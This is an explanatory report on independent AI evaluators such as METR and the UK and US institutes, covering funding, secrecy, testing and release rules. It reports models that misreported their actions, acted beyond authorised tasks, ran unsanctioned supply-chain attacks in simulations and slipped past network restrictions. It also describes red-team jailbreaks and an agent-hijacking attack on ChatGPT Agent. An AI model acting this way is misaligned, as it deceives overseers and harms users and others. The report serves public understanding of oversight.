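METR tells governments when it disagrees with them. It commented on the US institute's guidance, and in 2024 it responded to NIST's draft profile on generative AI and to a proposed rule that would have required developers to report on their most advanced models. In March 2025 it sent the Trump administration suggestions for its AI Action Plan. On 30 September 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the attack on Hugging Face and wider patterns in incidents involving AI agents.

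Evaluators can easily criticize a government that has asked for comments, because officials usually expect criticism when they ask. METR's review of AISI would be a much harder test of independence. AISI has already admitted several mistakes, and METR might conclude that there were others.

### What governments can keep secret

METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed within the organisation. METR says the levels apply to information about its funding and policy work as well as unreleased models. New staff practise answering sensitive questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Sensitive policy projects can have their own silos, so a researcher working on a company's model may not know what a colleague is doing for a government.

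This separation should reassure a company that has given METR access, but it makes METR's government work harder for the public to follow. The separation may also be why METR names AISI as a funder without giving an amount.

Governments often have good reasons to keep their tests secret, and evaluators who advise them have to accept some secrecy. Epoch AI says it always wants full editorial independence over anything it can publish, and prefers projects with public results. But it makes exceptions when it advises governments on sensitive topics, and tries to find a compromise. An evaluator can therefore be honest in everything it says publicly and still be unable to mention its most important advice.

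TIME reported in January 2025 that AISI also often did not disclose the results of its own tests, or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Both reasons are legitimate, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether results were withheld for those reasons or to avoid embarrassment. A non-profit that helps with such a test may have to keep its part of the results secret too.

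The British government also had an economic incentive not to antagonise AI companies, TIME noted, because ministers hoped the industry would help the economy and the companies could expand or withdraw it. In 2023 officials asked companies for the weights of their models, and dropped the request after the companies resisted. They did so partly because they thought it was more important to stay on good terms with the companies, and partly because they found they could do the tests they wanted without the weights.

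None of this is evidence that a government has changed an evaluator's findings, but the contract notices and funding pages would be unlikely to reveal it if one had. Pressure from companies is easier to see, because Anthropic's redactions and OpenAI's changes to the Hugging Face report are public knowledge. Readers would be unable to notice omissions from the work METR does privately for the European AI Office, because the text is not published.

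### Changes of political direction

TIME suggested in January 2025 that AISI's main attraction might be its stability at a time of uncertainty in Washington. The government renamed the institute the next month, but five months later it was still buying work on autonomous capabilities, under its contract with Rethink Priorities UK. The change of name probably made less practical difference to the non-profits that supply such tests than the announcement suggested.

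The American change went further, because CAISI also received tasks that fit the Trump administration's trade policy. METR did not shift its research the same way. It still lists its membership of NIST's consortium under the old name, which includes "Safety", and since the change it has done more work on loss of control, including the Frontier Risk Report. Private donors probably helped, since METR did not need an American government contract to continue.

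An administration can also influence evaluators by choosing which ones to work with. Some White House officials distrust the existing groups. This doesn't have to change METR's findings, but fewer people in government might use them. Other evaluators might then avoid subjects that officials dislike, especially if they depend on public contracts.

### The charge of closeness to effective altruism

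Critics who say evaluators are too close to effective altruism object to a shared outlook as well as personal ties. Many people in the movement believe that preventing an AI catastrophe should be a priority. If an evaluator's staff, donors and government contacts share the same view of AI, they may all make the same mistake.

METR and Epoch AI both have ties to the effective altruism movement. Two of METR's funders, Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, have roots in it, and Barnes has appealed for donations on its main online forum. Coefficient Giving, which provides much of Epoch AI's money, is one of the movement's largest funders. But METR also has many donors with no obvious connection to the movement, including Pew and Packard.

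METR says it takes no money from frontier developers, which addresses the complaint about companies but not the one about effective altruism. The ties exist because the research community is small, but they could still be harmful. The community's small size is also a reason to train more evaluators from other backgrounds.

METR's findings are better evidence. An organisation that wanted to exaggerate the danger would have had no reason to publish a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR concluded that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misaligned behaviour, some of them very alarming. It wrote that it knew of no case outside such demonstrations in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

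The movement's influence is easier to see in what METR chooses to study. METR spends most of its effort on whether humans could lose control of AI, and much less on fraud, discrimination or faulty advice. Donors can reasonably fund that focus, but a government that relied mainly on METR would learn a lot about one group of dangers and little about the others, even if all of METR's numbers were correct.

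## Whether test results affect a model's release

The developer normally decides what happens after a test, even when the evaluator is independent. It may repair a safeguard, limit what users can do with the model, or delay or drop the release. Often nothing visible changes, either because the test found nothing serious or because the developer released the model despite the findings.

Repairs are the best documented of these effects. It is much harder to find a case in which an outsider's findings stopped a release.

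### Repairs before and after launch

The most detailed public record concerns ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), AISI began attacking the product's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, two months before launch. AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests instead of one. It attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

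AISI's attacks led to more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by fixing its policy enforcement or retraining the classifiers that flag dangerous content. AISI also found settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation, and OpenAI corrected them.

By the end of testing, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Universal attacks were still possible, but developing one required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. AISI's testers could continue because OpenAI had switched off its banning system for them.

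OpenAI does not say when it made each repair, so how many came before ChatGPT Agent's launch is unclear. Some of AISI's reports probably led to fixes before then, since AISI was testing prototypes from May. VentureBeat reported that specialists in OpenAI's own network of testers made 110 attempts to break the safeguards, 16 of which exceeded the company's risk thresholds, and that engineers deployed fixes before launch.

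CAISI's best-known contribution came after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent. Early access had helped CAISI understand the design, but it attacked the released product. It found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker, then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The full attack worked about half the time and could have let someone control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is good evidence that government testing makes products safer, but CAISI found the flaws too late to affect OpenAI's decision to launch.

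AISI's director claims in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards revealed dozens of vulnerabilities and led to concrete improvements. He does not say how many the companies fixed before a release. Kanishka Narayan, then the UK's AI minister, was more definite about timing in a UK government statement, describing the aim as finding vulnerabilities and fixing them "before they are widely used".

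Repairing a safeguard also does not make it secure. In December 2025, AISI could still get round the protections of every system it had tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Penligent, a security vendor citing the GPT-5.6 system card, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks in every round of testing that model in 2026. According to Penligent, OpenAI countered those specific jailbreaks before release, but AISI expected to find similar ones.

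### A precaution instead of a delay

OpenAI also decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework. It therefore released the model with stronger safeguards, which limited what users could get from it but not who could use it. In the system card, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe biological harm. It acted as a precaution because earlier models had been close to the threshold and this one was slightly more capable.

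SecureBio supplied some of the outside evidence. Eight of its staff tested a version of ChatGPT Agent that would help with dangerous requests. They chose ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. On tasks where searching did not help much, the two were about equal. In one simulated task, ChatGPT Agent made partial progress towards obtaining a pathogen by evading an established control.

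These findings support OpenAI's caution, but they do not show that SecureBio caused it. OpenAI also had evidence from several other sources, not all of it consistent. Experts from Signature Science, a company that does national security research, did not find that the model helped significantly with designing new biological threats. Seven other specialists thought the model could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience. OpenAI did not explain how much weight it gave to each group, or whether it would have made the same decision without outside input.

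SecureBio's tests also show how hard it is to test a product that is still changing. During part of the testing, ChatGPT Agent began answering after one short step of reasoning instead of searching at length, and its scores fell below o3's. A developer that relied on those scores alone could have concluded that the product needed fewer safeguards.

### The release OpenAI dropped

The clearest case of a dropped release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. On 28 September the company announced it had shelved the model because of internal test results. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head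 of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

GPT-6.1 Astra had this fault but was also less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its limits. OpenAI gave up the launch but planned to investigate the cause of the fault and keep refining the underlying model.

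Press reports attribute OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra to the company's own tests and mention no outside evaluator of the model. However, AISI had found a similar fault in GPT-6 Astra before its release. In 29.2% of AISI's simulation runs, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested less. Sometimes GPT-6 Astra reasoned that an action was out of bounds and did it anyway, for instance because it considered the action harmless.

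AISI may have influenced the later decision by making OpenAI look harder for this fault. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after AISI tested it, so AISI could equally have influenced neither decision. AISI also ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the results were imperfect evidence about the public product.

OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious that September. It was disclosing a series of incidents, and Altman had just called for slower AI development. OpenAI had also interrupted some of its work after an incident rather than an evaluation. Digital Trends reports that it stopped a training run after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions, and paused other work with tools on its most capable systems.

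### When nothing visible changes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says that by December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models but had mostly shared its results within government and with developers. *AI Security Institute* (2025), a UK government factsheet published that month, claims that the testing helps companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions" but names no such decision.

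The claim may well be true. A company could postpone a launch by two weeks to deal with AISI's findings and never announce the original date. Outsiders would then see a new model and perhaps a paragraph about AISI in its system card, just as they would if the company had ignored the findings and launched on time.

The number of releases evaluators have stopped would be a poor measure of their influence, because sometimes the right response to a test is to change nothing. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, gave OpenAI no reason to hold the model back. A company that expects METR or AISI to look for a fault may also fix it before testing, and nobody would record that as an effect of the tests.

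A dated record of the testing would be more informative evidence. It would show what the testers reported before release, what the developer changed and which results would have led it to delay the release. OpenAI's account of its work with AISI provides part of this information for safeguards. Companies have published much less about how outside testers' results affected the decision to release a model.

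### Goodwill and compulsion

Papadatos was referring to this weakness when he told Curi that goodwill was not enough. Nobody outside OpenAI could have forced it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI could apply a lower standard to its next model without breaking a promise to any tester. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, made a stronger claim in May 2026, when the White House was considering oversight of testing. He said the White House was recognizing that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin (2026), in *White House working group on AI*).

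The main reply is that cooperation is faster than compulsion and gives testers deeper access. AISI's work on ChatGPT Agent supports the claim about deeper access. OpenAI gave AISI unfinished safeguards, internal policy guidance on biological misuse, a model with some protections removed and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also built special configurations for some tests and turned off particular defences so that AISI could examine the others separately. A regulator could demand many of these things by law, but compelling engineers to suggest what to try next would be harder. Engineers might also speak less freely if the regulator could fine their employer for what they said.

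OpenAI argues more narrowly that continuing collaboration can be deeper and more useful than a single test before release. This is convincing, but because it compares two voluntary arrangements, it does not show that compulsory testing would be slow or shallow. A law could also set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more.

The examples also involve problems that the developer wanted to solve. OpenAI had good reason to fix a flaw that let strangers hijack its customers' accounts, and the repair took a day. A finding that required it to abandon a profitable launch would be a much harder test of its goodwill. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up such a launch because of its own findings, but there is no comparable public case involving an outside evaluator's findings.

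Courts could also pressure developers, though usually after an incident. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to produce documents it would not have given an evaluator voluntarily.

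### What the law requires

Laws on outside testing now differ in who chooses the evaluator and whether a developer must have one. Companies are using the White House accord of September 2026 for some of the same purposes as these laws, though it is not a law itself.

| Rule | Who may evaluate | Who pays | Could METR qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, or independent experts appointed by the Commission | Probably the Commission | Probably, though its close work with developers could raise questions |
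| EU code of practice | Qualified outside evaluators chosen by the developer | Probably the developer, if there is a fee | Yes, and it could work unpaid, but it also advises the AI Office |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | Independent auditors | Probably the developer | Uncertain, because METR takes no fees from developers |
| California's frontier AI act | Any third party the developer chooses | Left to the parties | Yes |
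| White House accord | An "independent external auditor or evaluator", without a definition | Probably the company | Yes, and two companies already work with it |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts, who must be independent of AI developers, to evaluate it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

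The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Of these rules, this one comes closest to letting an outside finding decide whether a model is released. But the Act does not require every new model to have a licence before launch, so the Commission may act only after the public has the model.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not require them to hire outside evaluators. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, agree to also have qualified independent evaluators test these models. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect confidential information.

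A company does not need outside evaluators if it can show that its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it starts looking early and cannot find anyone qualified. The second exception could matter a lot while there are so few evaluators. The code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused, so Meta has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

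METR meets the code's requirements about as well as anyone. But a developer could choose METR as its independent evaluator while METR was advising the AI Office, which judges whether the developer has complied. METR might have to give up one of the two jobs.

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, so developers will no longer choose whether to have one. But a yearly audit is poorly suited to decisions about individual models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra within a few months of each other, so an auditor could easily arrive after both decisions. The audit would be more useful for checking whether the company had followed its own release rules throughout the year. METR could do this work, but only if it did not have to accept payment from the company.

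California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much third-party evaluators took part in assessing those risks. A company can comply by reporting that none took part. That disclosure may embarrass the company, but the act does not set qualifications for evaluators or give them a say over the release.

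### The White House accord

Trump and six technology leaders signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

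The outside auditor's job is narrower than a pre-deployment capability evaluation. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) calls for an assessment of whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could conclude that a company's controls worked as designed without asking whether the design was strict enough, or whether the model was too dangerous to release. If the auditor found a problem, the board committee would have to ensure that the company fixed it, but the accord does not require the company to delay a launch.

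The commitment also leaves open who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two companies could meet it with assessments of very different quality, and that one might hire the firm that had helped design its controls. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties and outside review of their work. Her own company sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from such rules, but her criticism is fair. Even under her proposals, the developer would decide whether a finding justified restricting a release.

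Companies have so far supplied their own definitions of an independent evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the accord and sets out what the company expects of an evaluator, including that it hold no shares in the company it evaluates. The post also announced METR's place inside Anthropic. OpenAI likewise linked its November agreements with four outside assessors to the accord. ITPro took this as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, but OpenAI claimed only that the work supported its commitments.

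Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfies the accord, which says very little about access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees. OpenAI replied that this kind of work had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

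The administration added deadlines when officials met the companies on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors, and announce how they planned to monitor whether models access digital systems in unexpected ways. They committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and would aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

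These dates make it easier to check whether companies follow the accord, for example by naming an auditor by the end of the year. But the White House did not announce a penalty for missing a deadline, and the companies will write the minimum standards themselves. The accord says it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law later. On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who will coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February, just after the companies' last deadline.
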